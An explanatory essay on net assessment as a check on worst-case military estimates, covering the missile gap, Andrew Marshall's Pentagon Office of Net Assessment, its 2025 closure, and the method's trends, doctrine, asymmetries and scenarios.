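# Net assessment and the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment as a check on worst-case estimates

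## Worst-case estimates and what a net comparison adds

Net assessment judges how a country stands against a rival by comparing both sides' strengths and weaknesses, doctrines, and force trends, and by considering how the two would act on each other in peace or war. *Measures of Power* (2019), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recounts how it took its American form in the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which Andrew Marshall ran from its founding in 1973 until he retired in 2015. Marshall had trained as an economist and spent more than twenty years at the RAND Corporation, a defence research institute. In *Evaluating Military Balances Through the Lens of Net Assessment*, Thomas Skypek (2010) quotes the questions Marshall wanted such work to answer: whether the United States had a problem, how big it was, whether it was getting worse or better, and what caused it. Marshall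 left remedies to policymakers. Paul Bracken (2006) explains in *Net Assessment* that "net" has the same meaning as in net profit. A firm subtracts its costs from its revenue, and a net assessor likewise accounts for both sides' actions before judging the competition.

A threat assessment, which is more familiar than a net assessment, estimates a rival's forces or intentions without considering one's own side. At least twice in the 1950s, American threat assessments greatly overstated Soviet strength. Whether net assessment later restrained or reinforced that tendency is an open question. It still matters because governments now have to judge rival AI programs on little evidence too.

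### Why estimates lean toward the worst case

In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, the historian Raymond Garthoff divides the American assessment of the Soviet threat into intentions (whether Soviet leaders meant to attack), capabilities (what forces they had and would have in a few years) and strategy (how they would use those forces). Nearly all the collection and analysis went into capabilities, while analysts often settled intentions and strategy by assumption.

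Where evidence is lacking, an analyst can assume either the most likely value or the most dangerous plausible one. The second choice produces a worst-case estimate. Garthoff found that nobody in Washington directly asked whether policy should address the most likely threat or the most dangerous one. Intelligence officers partly answered the question themselves by hedging their estimates upward. They reasoned that an underestimate could bring defeat, while an overestimate would only mean too much insurance.

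That reasoning is respectable up to a point, and simple decision theory makes it precise. Suppose each missile an analyst misses is *k* times as bad as each nonexistent missile the analyst counts. The estimate with the lowest expected loss is then the value that the true number has a 1/(*k* + 1) chance of exceeding. If the two errors are equally bad, that value is the median. If missing a missile is nine times as bad, it is the value with a 10% chance of proving too low. A planner who holds that view and plans on that figure is hedging by a definite amount.

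Incentives also push analysts toward worst-case estimates. An analyst who misses an attack has no defence afterwards, whereas one who forecasts a force that never appears can say that the rival changed course. Budgets also grow with perceived threats. Greg Thielmann, in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, points out that the Air Force stood to gain from high estimates of Soviet missiles, though he thinks its motive is hard to establish. He adds that the government often hires firms to assess foreign weapons when the same firms could win contracts to counter them. The rival may also exaggerate its own strength. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of factories turning out missiles "like sausages", and told his son that what mattered was that Americans believed in Soviet power.

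Not every worst-case estimate is threat inflation, which means presenting a danger as greater than the available evidence supports. In *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, Trevor Thrall and Jane Cramer (2009) define the term more narrowly, as an attempt by elites to create more concern than a disinterested analysis would justify. They concede that many scholars find this definition imperfect. One difficulty is that it depends on intent, so it leaves out honest analysts, who can mislead a government just as badly as cynical ones.

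A more practical test is whether the reader can tell that an estimate is deliberately cautious. Robert McNamara's "Mutual Deterrence" speech (1967) passes it. McNamara, then Secretary of Defense, said that security depended on "assuming a worst plausible case", because American forces had to survive a surprise attack and still destroy the attacker. He then listed those forces, among them 1,000 Minuteman missile launchers and 41 Polaris submarines, and said that the Soviet Union could not disarm the United States in a first strike. The audience could therefore tell his assumption from his belief. If he had given only the pessimistic assumption, as a description of Soviet power, he would have exaggerated the threat.

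### Caution stacked on caution

Much of the exaggeration in worst-case estimates comes from adding caution in several places at once. Suppose an analyst estimates how many warheads a rival has by multiplying four independent factors: the number of factories, the missiles each factory makes in a year, the years of production, and the warheads on each missile. To be prudent, the analyst sets every factor at 1.5 times the best estimate, a value that the true figure has a 10% chance of exceeding. Each choice looks moderate, but together they make the final number about five times the best estimate, because 1.5 to the fourth power is 5.06.

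The chance that the truth exceeds 5.06 times the best estimate is about 0.5%, if the errors are independent and each factor is lognormal with the best estimate as its median. Lognormal means that the factor's logarithm follows a bell curve. The 10% point of a bell curve lies 1.28 standard deviations above the middle, so each factor's logarithm has a standard deviation of ln(1.5)/1.28, or about 0.32. Because independent errors partly cancel, the standard deviation for the logarithm of the product of four factors is only twice as large, about 0.63. The logarithm of 5.06 is 1.62, which is 2.56 standard deviations above the middle.

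So an analyst who meant to accept a 10% risk has accepted a 0.5% risk, and nothing in the working shows it. A planner who thought underestimates were nine times as bad as overestimates now behaves as if they were about 190 times as bad. If the analyst had applied the caution once, to the product, the result would have been 2.25 times the best estimate.

The result depends on the four factors being independent. A common cause, such as a secret crash program, might make them all high together. The errors would then stop cancelling, and in the extreme case the truth would exceed the stacked figure 10% of the time. An analyst who suspects such a program should say so and give it a probability, since multiplying cautious guesses represents it poorly.

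### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American estimates of the coming Soviet missile force jumped. Garthoff's figures for operational launchers, and one from a 1968 review by Howard Stoertz preserved in CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), show how far off those estimates were.

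| Estimate | Projected for | Launchers projected | Launchers deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| National estimate, December 1957 | mid-1961 | up to 500 | 4 |
| National estimate, February 1960 | mid-1961 | 140–200 | 4 |
| Air Force, December 1960 | mid-1964 | up to 950 | 209 |
| National estimate, June 1961 | mid-1964 | up to 400 | 209 |
| Air Force, June 1961 | mid-1965 | up to 1,150 | 209 |

Analysts had good evidence on missile tests and almost none on production or deployment. Sherman Kent, who oversaw the national estimates, drafted a briefing note in February 1961 admitting that his office would have preferred to give no numbers. It gave them because the ICBM was the one threat the United States could not answer. In an annex that June, the CIA (1961) explained that estimators had to rely heavily on indirect evidence and insights into Soviet military thinking. According to Stoertz, they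 also reasoned that missiles might have been deployed even though they had no firm evidence of it. That reasoning was sound, but it meant that failing to find missiles could do little to lower the estimate.

The estimates dropped suddenly when satellites photographed the likely deployment areas. The September 1961 estimate, the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers, and even the low end of that range was too high. The head of Air Force intelligence dissented, maintaining that there were about 50.

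The December 1957 projection was too high by a factor of 125. Stacked caution cannot explain an error that large, since it produced only a factor of five in the example. Moving away from worst cases did not fix the problem either. Thielmann notes that in January 1960 the Pentagon switched from presenting what the Soviets could build to presenting what they probably would build. The probable figure, 140 to 200, was still at least 35 times too high. Both estimates were wrong because they rested on the belief that Soviet leaders would deploy their first ICBM in quantity as fast as they could. Those leaders had decided in about 1958 to build only a handful of that cumbersome missile and wait for a better one.

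### The argument for a net comparison

Would a comparison of the two sides have done better? The argument that it would, and that net assessment therefore corrects worst-case estimates in general, rests on five premises:

1. A net comparison counts one's own side, so a large rival force does not look decisive just because it is large.
2. It models interaction, including how the rival would respond to what one builds.
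3. It counts the rival's costs and weaknesses as well as its weapons.
4. It studies the rival's own view of the competition, which guards against mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival thinks and measures as one does oneself.
5. The people who make it have no program to defend.

The missile gap best supports the premise about one's own side. Thielmann reports that the United States never had fewer deployed ICBMs than the Soviet Union during the supposed gap. In WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, McNamara recalled concluding within weeks of taking office in 1961 that the United States led in missiles and was much stronger in nuclear forces overall.

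Yet the gap itself came from a comparison. Stoertz wrote that American intelligence "did not make comparisons as such". Politicians and commentators made them, setting estimated Soviet capabilities against planned American programs. Including American forces helps only if analysts count both sides by the same rule, and even then a wildly wrong Soviet number gives a wrong balance. Attention to American forces could also add to the alarm. When estimators considered the American bases that Soviet missiles might hit, they saw that the bases were unprotected and concluded that 1961 would be a year of special danger.

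Garthoff writes that estimators, with rare exceptions, treated Soviet intentions and forces as given, when American programs were partly shaping them. This blind spot matters for the insurance argument because extra military spending that provokes the rival into building more does harm beyond the wasted money.

Bracken gives an example from RAND in the 1950s of analysts missing an opponent's weakness. Soviet long-range bombers had such unreliable engines that few could have reached the United States. A few intelligence officers knew this but had to keep it secret. RAND's analysts then wrote studies that badly overstated Soviet striking power, and their Pentagon readers could not tell that anything was missing. An office that brought together what was known about both sides might have caught the error, but only if someone had told it about the engines.

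Studying a rival's own view can raise or lower an estimate. American planners cared most about weapons that could cross oceans, and they assumed that Soviet planners did too. They expected the Soviets to have up to 850 tanker aircraft by 1959 to extend the range of their bombers, but the Soviets acquired no more than about 70. Garthoff shows that the same assumption led the Americans to underestimate the missiles aimed at Europe and Asia. In 1960 they thought the Soviet Union needed 250 launchers for its medium- and intermediate-range missiles, but it built 709. Better insight into Soviet priorities would have lowered the tanker estimate and raised the launcher estimate, so its benefit is greater accuracy rather than a check on high estimates.

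Independence from weapons programs removes one source of error, but it leaves an analyst just as short of evidence as everyone else. The Air Force, which wanted bombers and missiles of its own, produced the highest numbers, while Army and Navy intelligence came much closer to the truth. The CIA and the State Department had no missiles to buy, but they also overestimated. Garthoff places State's intelligence bureau nearly as high as the Air Force, and the CIA in a "high middle position".

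### The opposite hypothesis

Net assessment may also do the reverse of what its defenders hope, by finding new dangers and lending them authority. The method directs attention to asymmetries, differences between rivals that give one of them an advantage, and it is easy to mistake an asymmetry for a deficiency. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes this happening in a current debate over regional nuclear weapons, where a rival's larger stock of one type of weapon has come to be treated as a gap in deterrence. Worst-case assumptions can also enter through scenarios, since somebody has to choose how the imagined war begins. And an analyst who has visibly counted both sides' forces will seem more even-handed than one who has counted only the enemy's, whether or not the counting was done well.

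In an early example, before Marshall's office existed, a subcommittee evaluated for President Eisenhower how a nuclear war between the two countries might go. Skypek recounts that after its January 1956 report, Eisenhower wrote in his diary of almost total economic collapse and of some 65% of the population needing medical care, most with no chance of getting it. Marshall later judged that the group's work had considerable influence on how top officials saw the nuclear balance. The description of the damage may have been quite accurate. But American intelligence was then projecting 700 to 800 Soviet heavy bombers, and the Soviet Union never fielded more than 150, plus about 50 fitted out as tankers. If the subcommittee used those projections, it passed the inflated number on to the president in the more persuasive form of a net evaluation.

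Defenders of net assessment praise it for finding dangers that others had overlooked. Bracken credits it with identifying Asia as an arena of military competition in the 1980s, when few people saw a security problem there beyond Korea, and CNAS (2025) says that the office foresaw China's military challenge decades ahead. Accurate warnings do not inflate a threat, so these cases do not count against the method, but they do show that it has no built-in tendency to lower estimates. Net assessment was a check on worst-case estimates only if it made American judgments of Soviet power more accurate than threat assessments of the same date, and for some reason other than better reconnaissance photographs.

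## The office, its independence and its closure in 2025

Whether net assessors have a program to defend depends on where they work and whom they answer to. American governments have placed them under the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, on the White House staff and in the Office of the Secretary of Defense. Each arrangement freed them from some pressures and exposed them to others.

### The Net Evaluation Subcommittee, 1953 to 1965

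The Net Evaluation Subcommittee, whose January 1956 report so disturbed Eisenhower, fell far short of the premise. The National Security Council (NSC), the president's forum for foreign and defence policy, created its first version on 19 January 1953, President Truman's last full day in office, and Eisenhower made it permanent in 1955. Each year the subcommittee estimated how a nuclear war would go, usually looking no more than two years ahead. Skypek lists its members as the Joint Chiefs, the CIA and two interdepartmental committees on intelligence and internal security. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs presided over the evaluation while also speaking for the services whose bombers and missiles it covered.

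These reports do not clearly show the exaggeration of the enemy that one might expect from such a body. According to the National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014), the subcommittee at first projected that the United States would prevail in a global nuclear war, though with dreadful losses. Its final report described a "nuclear stalemate". Soviet nuclear forces grew over those years, so the change is not evidence of threat inflation. It does not show that the reports were accurate either, because American intelligence overstated the Soviet force for much of the period.

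Robert McNamara ended the subcommittee, which the White House discontinued in March 1965. In a December 1964 memo quoted by the Center for Public Integrity, he acknowledged that its reports had been useful in 1958 but called its contribution "marginal" compared with the studies that the Joint Chiefs and the Pentagon had since taken on. According to Skypek, McNamara also thought its last report was an inadequate basis for planning. McNamara may well have been right about the duplication, but the change also moved the evaluation of nuclear war from the White House to a department that bought forces.

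Skypek considers the timing unfortunate because the Limited Test Ban Treaty had come into force in October 1963, and American analysts could now learn less about Soviet weapons by sampling the air after tests. The argument is good for warhead design but weaker for missile numbers, which satellites could count by then.

### From the White House to the Pentagon, 1971 to 1973

Net assessment came back because President Nixon was unhappy with his intelligence on Soviet forces. In March 1971 James Schlesinger, then a budget official, finished a review of the intelligence agencies in which he found serious faults in their analysis and blamed their tangled organisation. That November Nixon set up a Net Assessment Group on the NSC staff to help his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, and Marshall came to lead it. The group's first duty was to monitor the reorganisation of intelligence, and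 its second was to compare American and Soviet capabilities.

On 6 December 1971 the Defense Department issued a directive creating its own Director of Net Assessment. By March 1972 Fred Wikner was acting as director while also heading the department's Office of Net Technical Assessment, which compared the two sides' weapons.

Neither the White House nor the Pentagon got far at first. Marshall's memos to Kissinger, which the CIA released with Kissinger's *Program for National Net Assessment* (1973), describe the delay. In August 1972 Marshall's group proposed a study of how efficiently the American and Soviet military establishments worked. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird did not want a group from several departments to do it and objected to starting without a well-understood method. Kissinger agreed in October to a slower approach but preferred to wait until after the presidential election.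 The group tried again in late November, but the meeting that was supposed to move the matter forward never took place.

By March 1973 Marshall was prepared to drop the idea if nothing started within a couple of months. He told Kissinger that the Pentagon effort serving Laird directly "never really produced anything". One of his five options was for his own small staff to write the studies. He expected these to be interesting, but warned that agencies that had taken no part could dispute the conclusions. Excluding the departments would therefore give an assessor more independence but less authority.

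Another option was to have the departments jointly study how net assessment should work. Marshall doubted that this would yield much of value and called it a "ploy" to draw in the main players, but Kissinger took it up anyway. Kissinger's *National Security Study Memorandum 178*, dated 29 March 1973, gave a group from the State Department, the Pentagon and the CIA, chaired by Marshall, until 15 May to define the process, discuss methods and propose procedures. Marshall asked that the group not negotiate a fixed list of first topics, since that would limit Kissinger's choices. He was right to be concerned, because a department could avoid having to contest an awkward assessment by keeping the question off the list.

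The result was a standing committee, which Kissinger announced in June in *National Security Decision Memorandum 224*. It had representatives of State, Defense and the director of central intelligence, under an NSC chairman. The group's paper, which Nixon approved, let the president or Kissinger choose the subjects and in most cases gave each study to a single agency. The NSC's intelligence committee, which Kissinger also chaired, would review the results. Under these rules the Pentagon could easily have ended up assessing its own military balance with the Soviet Union.

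That arrangement lasted about five months. Schlesinger, a close friend of Marshall's from RAND, became secretary of defense in the summer of 1973. Marshall had written in June that Schlesinger would create a "focal point" for net assessment in his immediate office, and that without one the work could get bogged down in bureaucratic turf disputes. Skypek says Marshall was appointed the Pentagon's Director of Net Assessment on 18 October, while the Department of Defense (2026) counts his tenure from 16 November. Before the end of November, the authority to commission assessments had passed to the secretary of defense.

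Marshall, whose name became almost inseparable from net assessment, combined techniques that other people had developed into one framework suited to what policymakers wanted to know. By December 1969 Laird's staff had drafted proposals for net assessments of strategic bombers and of American troop cuts in NATO, and a month later for a net assessment office. Eisenhower's subcommittee had long worked through imagined wars. In April 1973 the diplomat Seymour Weiss sent Marshall a memo suggesting war games, computer simulations and mathematical models. Because the method drew on other people's techniques, others could learn it, but Marshall's personal standing with successive secretaries would be much harder to replace.

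### Moorer's objection and the case for civilians

Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, was the only official Kissinger consulted who opposed the 1973 plan. He argued that nobody had properly defined net assessment and that the Joint Chiefs, not civilians, should assess military matters.

His complaint about the definition was fair. Laird had said much the same, and Marshall himself believed in 1972 that the methods needed for good assessments did not yet exist. The dispute over civilians is harder to settle. Officers know things about their forces that tables of equipment don't show, such as whether a unit at full strength on paper could fight next week. But the Joint Chiefs led the services that competed for weapons money, and the missile gap had shown how far a service's estimates could err in favor of its budget.

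Eliot Cohen, Marshall's military assistant in the 1980s, later argued for civilian leadership. In Skypek's summary of his case, net assessment needs continuity, but officers change jobs every two or three years. Civilians also find it easier to keep a policymaker's perspective, and officers tend to see themselves as apolitical technical experts and avoid difficult political questions. The continuity argument is the strongest, because a military balance shifts over decades and an officer who soon moves on never has to answer for a forecast. The claim that officers see themselves as apolitical experts is a generalisation, and Moorer, who fought openly over who should advise the government, does not fit it well.

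The services remained involved in the process under civilian leadership. The office employed serving officers, who would normally return to their services and so had reason to be careful about their services' favourite programs. The services also held much of the data on American forces, and Cohen found them reluctant to give a civilian office assessments that criticised American capabilities and readiness.

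That reluctance could bias a comparison in either direction. A service that hides its weaknesses makes the United States look stronger, which reduces alarm, but a service asking for money has an incentive to make the country look weaker. Although the assessor has no program of its own, it still relies on figures from people with programs to defend.

### A dozen staff and one main reader

The office was tiny by Pentagon standards. In 2025 CNAS put its staff at about a dozen and its research budget at roughly $20 million, or some $1.7 million per staff member. That was too much research for the staff to do themselves, so the office relied on contractors, many of them think tanks and research organisations. Even contractors with no weapons to sell wanted the next contract, which gave them a reason to study what interested the director and perhaps to find what he expected.

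Outsiders could see little of this. *Hegseth closes Pentagon office focused on future wars* (2025), a New York Times report carried by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, describes the office as "small, often secretive and sometimes opaque". Skypek notes that many of the primary sources remain classified and that people learned the craft mainly by apprenticeship, since it had no textbooks. Secrecy let the office tell a defense secretary unwelcome things without an immediate public fight, but it also kept almost everyone outside from comparing its forecasts with what happened.

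The office's main advantage was that its director reported directly to the secretary and deputy secretary of defense, without first having to satisfy the military services. This did not guarantee the secretary's attention, and the office's influence depended on who held the post. Skypek finds that it peaked under Harold Brown (1977–81) and Donald Rumsfeld and was lowest under Caspar Weinberger (1981–87) and William Cohen.

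Brown sent findings from the office's assessments to the White House, where they contributed to President Carter's 1980 directive on nuclear strategy. Under Weinberger the office had much less to do with the Pentagon's leaders. William Taft, who became deputy secretary in 1984, told Skypek that he had relatively little contact with Marshall. The office did still support research for a less senior official, Fred Iklé, the under secretary for policy.

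Weinberger ran the Pentagon during most of Ronald Reagan's military build-up, when official warnings about Soviet power were at their strongest. If the office had so little influence on him, it deserves little direct blame for those warnings and little credit for restraining them. But the evidence for the ranking is thin. It comes largely from Barry Watts, a former member of Marshall's staff, who himself called Marshall's influence subtle and hard to pin down.

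An assessor can also become attached to an idea, as a service can to an aircraft. In 1992 Andrew Krepinevich, then a military assistant in the office, wrote an assessment of how new technology and new ways of fighting might transform war. Marshall recommended that the secretary set up a senior group to study the implications, and from 1994 Deputy Secretary John Deutch chaired one. Marshall may have been right about the coming change, but an office that has promoted a thesis at that level has a reason to defend it. Because he was director for 41 years, no successor came in during that time to review his old forecasts independently.

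### The closure and the partial return

On 7 February 2025 Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to ask the new defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, whether the office was still necessary. Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025) quotes his concern that it was "not performing its mission for the taxpayer" and had wasted money. He charged that the office had neglected the net assessments it was created to make while paying for other work. He asked for information on the net assessments it had produced since 2007 and on ten years of its contracts.

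Five weeks later, in a memo of 13 March, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to reassign the office's civilians, return its military staff to their services and end all its contracts. He gave the deputy secretary 30 days to produce a plan for rebuilding the office in line with his own priorities. The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, promised a new version "in alignment with the department's strategic priorities" (Bertuca 2025, *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment*).

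Saving money is a weak explanation for closing the whole office. The Independent reported a claimed saving of over $20 million a year, which is about 0.002% of a Pentagon budget of around $850 billion. But Grassley's complaint does not depend on the amount, since a small office can still waste its budget.

The dispute was also political. *Hegseth Guts Pentagon Office That Gifted Lucrative Contracts* (2025), a hostile article in the conservative outlet The Federalist, focused on a contractor it linked to what it called the "Russia collusion hoax", meaning the allegations about Donald Trump and Russia. *Eliminating the Pentagon’s think tank is a senseless mistake* (2025), an opinion piece in The Hill, described the closure as "vendetta-driven". Neither article established whether the office had been producing good net assessments.

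Krepinevich, a former insider, wrote the fullest defence of the office. His essay *Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust*, which CNAS also published, credits it with independent and often contrarian analysis. He knew the office well but was hardly a neutral judge of it. Its early warnings about China date from decades ago, so they do not show what it had produced since 2007, which is what Grassley asked. The classified record might support the office, but the public cannot check it.

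*Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (2025), published by Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies, predicted larger consequences. It warned that the closure would push the Pentagon toward short-term concerns, weaken its analysis of Chinese strategy and raise the risk of miscalculation. But the shift toward the short term had begun earlier. Ashton Carter, then secretary of defense, wanted assessments of near-term threats alongside the long-range studies when he appointed James Baker to succeed Marshall in 2015. The paper's warning that the closure could significantly alter the military competition with China also seems too strong, because the office's influence had always depended on whether the secretary was listening.

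On 24 October 2025, more than seven months after the order, the Washington Post reported that Hegseth had restored the office but downgraded it and given it a smaller budget. Yet in July 2026 the Department of Defense still listed both the office and the director's post as disestablished, with Baker as the last director. The chapter containing that entry covers both abolished positions and positions that have lost their former rank, so the explanation is probably that a reduced office exists but its head no longer holds Marshall's old rank as a principal adviser to the secretary.

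### Dependence on one official

Reporting to the secretary protected the office from everyone below him. The services could withhold data and complain, but they could not edit an assessment before it reached him. Marshall wanted this arrangement in 1973 because the alternative was a committee on which every department had a vote, and he had just spent months watching such committees stall.

The same arrangement gave the office no protection from the secretary. It survived the terms of seventeen secretaries, from Schlesinger to Lloyd Austin, before Hegseth closed it with one memo. No public evidence shows that he closed it because he disliked a particular finding. But the promise to rebuild it around his priorities is still worrying, because an assessor whose topics follow the secretary's priorities will find it hard to tell him they are wrong.

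The secretary also has the largest program of all to defend, the defence budget. A secretary who wants more money from Congress can use alarming assessments, and the office worked for him alone. But he must also choose between competing weapons and services, and for that he needs an honest comparison, preferably a secret one. The premise therefore holds better when a secretary uses net assessment to make decisions in private than when he uses it to win an argument in public.

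In 2022 Britain's Ministry of Defence opened the Secretary of State's Office for Net Assessment and Challenge, whose name ties it to one minister. The office also has the task of disputing the ministry's assumptions, which is useful only while the minister wants to hear the disputes. Australia's 2023 Defence Strategic Review recommended building net assessment into the planning of the country's forces. That gives assessments a regular audience but also brings them closer to decisions about what to buy, whereas Marshall had tried to keep diagnosis separate from remedies.

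Congress could give an assessor a stronger legal footing by creating the post in law. Hegseth removed the Director of Net Assessment by administrative action, but abolishing the post of Chief Management Officer, which Congress had created in a 2016 law, took another law, passed in 2021.

Even so, a law may preserve an office without preserving much of its capacity. Congress requires the Pentagon to have an office that oversees the testing of major weapons. Its work resembles net assessment in that its job is to report bad news about programs that other people want. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025) reports that in May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office's civilian staff cut to 30, saying that the cuts would save $300 million a year. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reports that by August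 2026 the Pentagon had also stopped publishing the office's test reports. A law meant to protect a net assessment office would therefore have to protect its staff, its access to data and its right to report to Congress, as well as its existence.

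## How a net assessment is made

Admiral Moorer complained in 1973 that nobody had properly defined net assessment, but Marshall had been working toward a definition for years. In *Problems of Estimating Military Power*, a RAND paper, Marshall (1966) argued that a country has military power only relative to some other country. Calling the American forces of 1966 stronger than those of 1960 means little if other countries' forces have grown too. Comparing tables of troops and weapons, he wrote, evades the problem because the tables leave out distance, bases and supply. In 1940 the Germans routed French and British forces that looked equal to theirs on paper.

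He also doubted that power is transitive. Country A might be stronger than B, and B stronger than C, without A being stronger than C, for instance if C lies beyond the reach of A's army. An assessor therefore has to name two sides and a war they might fight before judging which is stronger.

### Diagnosis without prescription

Marshall formally defined net assessment in a National Security Council memo of 16 August 1972, which *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments* (Watts, 2017) quotes at length. A net assessment was to carefully compare American weapons, forces and policies with those of other countries, including their doctrine, training, supply, likely effectiveness, and how each side designed and bought its equipment. It would "highlight efficiency and inefficiency in the way we and others do things", but would not recommend how large the forces should be.

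Marshall set out his four questions in a memo of April 1973. A threat assessment cannot answer even the first, whether the United States has a problem, because that depends on American goals and the means available to pursue them as well as on Soviet forces. The last question, about causes, matters for forecasting. Bracken notes that Soviet design bureaus with political influence received a disproportionate share of weapons funding. An analyst who mistakes such a bureau's output for part of a war plan will make wrong forecasts about what comes next.

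The paper that Nixon approved in June 1973, as summarised in the official notes to Kissinger's decision memorandum, made "diagnosis" the primary role of net assessment. This makes sense because an adviser who already favours a solution is likely to find the problem it solves. In practice the office applied the rule loosely. Marshall's 1976 format for assessments ended with emerging problems and opportunities, and identifying an opportunity comes close to recommending action. The memo that accompanied Krepinevich's *The Military-Technical Revolution* (1992) raised four "strategic management issues" and proposed a meeting about what its recipient might do.

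### The four elements

Skypek, following Eliot Cohen, divides a net assessment into trends, doctrine, asymmetries and scenarios.

To show a trend, an assessor needs counts of the same thing on both sides over many years, such as weapons bought or money spent. The assessor can then see whether a problem is growing, which is easy to miss from one year to the next. Bracken, writing in 2006, gives the example of the Chinese missile force facing Taiwan, which had grown from almost nothing to more than 800 missiles in twenty years.

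Trends become unreliable sooner than they appear to on a chart. Marshall thought in 1966 that existing programs largely fix a rival's forces for only four or five years. Forecasting further ahead requires understanding how the rival's military bureaucracy makes decisions, and he believed nobody did. Yet Skypek describes assessments that look twenty to twenty-five years ahead. Most of a forecast that long is hypothesis, and an assessor can slip a worst case into it by extending the steepest trend.

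Doctrine means how each side intends to fight. The evidence comes from manuals, military journals, exercises and sometimes war. After the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, Schlesinger wanted to know how Soviet weapons and tactics had performed against American ones. Rear Admiral Cramer's record of a Pentagon meeting on 2 November lists questions for the study, including whether the Arab armies had followed Soviet doctrine, how closely they resembled the Soviet armies in Europe, and what difference European weather would make. Without those answers, an Arab tank crew's failure would be weak evidence of how a Soviet crew would perform.

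Published doctrine can also mislead. Marshall found that the Soviet Union had begun almost all its revolutionary weapons programs under Stalin, when its military journals were stagnant. After Stalin's death the journals debated strategy energetically, but the forces changed very little. An analyst who relied on the journals would have expected the big changes to come after his death.

To find asymmetries, analysts collect the same facts about both sides, including unflattering ones about their own, and list which side has the advantage in each area. Marshall described an attempt to map how far the United States and China could each project forces in Asia. For each country, analysts drew a line marking how far out the existing transport could support a given number of units. Contrary to what people often said, the two countries could support equal forces at points well inside the continent,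 even in terrain as difficult as India's northern borders. A count of Chinese divisions would not have shown this, because it leaves out the roads and railways needed to supply them.

A scenario sets out how a war begins, what each side wants, who joins in and how long the fighting lasts. Assessors use it to test whether the advantages on the list would matter. They often play scenarios as war games, in which a Red team plays the rival, a Blue team plays the assessors' own country and a Control team umpires. Forces that look ample in one scenario can look far too weak in another, so an assessor needs to run several.

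Marshall's 1976 format also had a separate section for key uncertainties, which was a useful protection against hidden caution.

### Mirror-imaging

Mirror-imaging can spoil any of these elements. Marshall called one form of it the "symmetry syndrome", in which planners tend to match an opponent's forces. When the opponent buys bombers, they tend to buy more bombers, although better air defences might make more sense. Matching spares them the hard work of calculating how a war would go.

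Marshall saw the same habit at the 1958 Surprise Attack Conference, where Western delegates wanted to monitor missiles and long-range bombers. The Soviet delegates maintained that any surprise attack would require mobilising ground forces first, so inspectors needed to watch only a narrow zone in Central Europe. Each side spent the conference trying to persuade the other. Marshall pointed out that the West could have offered to let the Soviets watch its ground forces in return for watching their missiles. Nobody proposed this because negotiators assumed that a fair agreement had to be symmetrical.

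A subtler mistake is to treat the rival government as one rational mind. When a Soviet tank marshal wrote against spending on rockets, American analysts tended to read the article as his considered view of modern war. Andrew Marshall thought the officer was probably speaking for the tank forces in a contest over resources.

Skypek recommends war games as a safeguard against mirror-imaging, but Marshall's experience with a RAND planning game suggests that the games need safeguards too. Players designed Red and Blue forces over a series of simulated years. Even under tight budget rules, the forces were too efficient, because players scrapped old weapons faster than real governments do and spent more of their money on new ones. An assessor who treats the Red force from such a game as a forecast will credit the rival with a stronger force than a real bureaucracy could build.

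### Neighbouring methods

Net assessment borrows from several other kinds of analysis but differs from each of them. Suppose the Pentagon is studying how to ship reinforcements to Europe in wartime. An intelligence estimate gives the number and range of Soviet submarines. Systems analysis, the quantitative comparison of options that McNamara's Pentagon favoured, finds the cheapest mix of escorts and aircraft that will get a given tonnage across. A war game shows what commanders might do after losing a convoy. A red team, a group assigned to attack its own side's plan, looks for ways to defeat the operation. A net assessor may use all of this work to judge whether the American ability to reinforce Europe is improving or declining, and why.

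In 1966 Marshall described systems analysis as the most sophisticated approach anyone had to estimating military power, because it at least tried to work out how particular wars would end. By the 1970s he thought it oversimplified complex problems by reducing them to purely quantitative terms. Bracken adds that its optimising techniques need a well-structured problem, which net assessors seldom have at the outset, and that systems analysis usually ignored bureaucratic behaviour. He also found game theory of little use. His advice is to "model simple and think complex", because large models often rest on assumptions chosen to make the modelling easier.

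### What comparable forces cost, 1973

*National Security Study Memorandum 186* (Kissinger, 1973), issued on 1 September, ordered the first national net assessment. It was to compare what the United States and the Soviet Union paid to produce, maintain and operate comparable forces. The Pentagon would do the work, starting with ground forces, with help from the State Department and the director of central intelligence. Kissinger wanted it to compare the costs and performance of similar units and give the main reasons for any difference.

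The question had grown out of Marshall's attempt in 1970 to compare the two countries' forces as a whole. As Watts recounts, he mostly ended up listing the obstacles. Intelligence on Soviet supply, training and readiness was thin or missing. He could conclude only that the United States paid more for both soldiers and weapons. An American F-4 fighter cost about $4 million and a Soviet MiG-21 about $1 million.

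At those prices, equal spending buys equal air power only if one F-4 is as effective as four MiG-21s. If it is as effective as six, the F-4 is the better buy, but if it is only as effective as two, the United States gets less air power than the Soviet Union for the same money. Besides aircraft counts and budgets, an assessor needs to know what each aircraft can do in the war at issue and needs a dollar price for the MiG-21 that can be trusted.

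Kissinger asked for a first report by 1 November 1973. A paper attached to Cramer's record of the meeting the next day still described what the first phase might achieve. According to the paper, the basic aim was to find out whether the Americans were "pricing ourselves out of the market" in national defence. It added that detailed descriptions of the forces, "especially our own forces", were not conveniently available. Schlesinger had a related question about America's allies, who seemed to get little military strength for their money. The paper suggested that studying them might show where American costs were heading.

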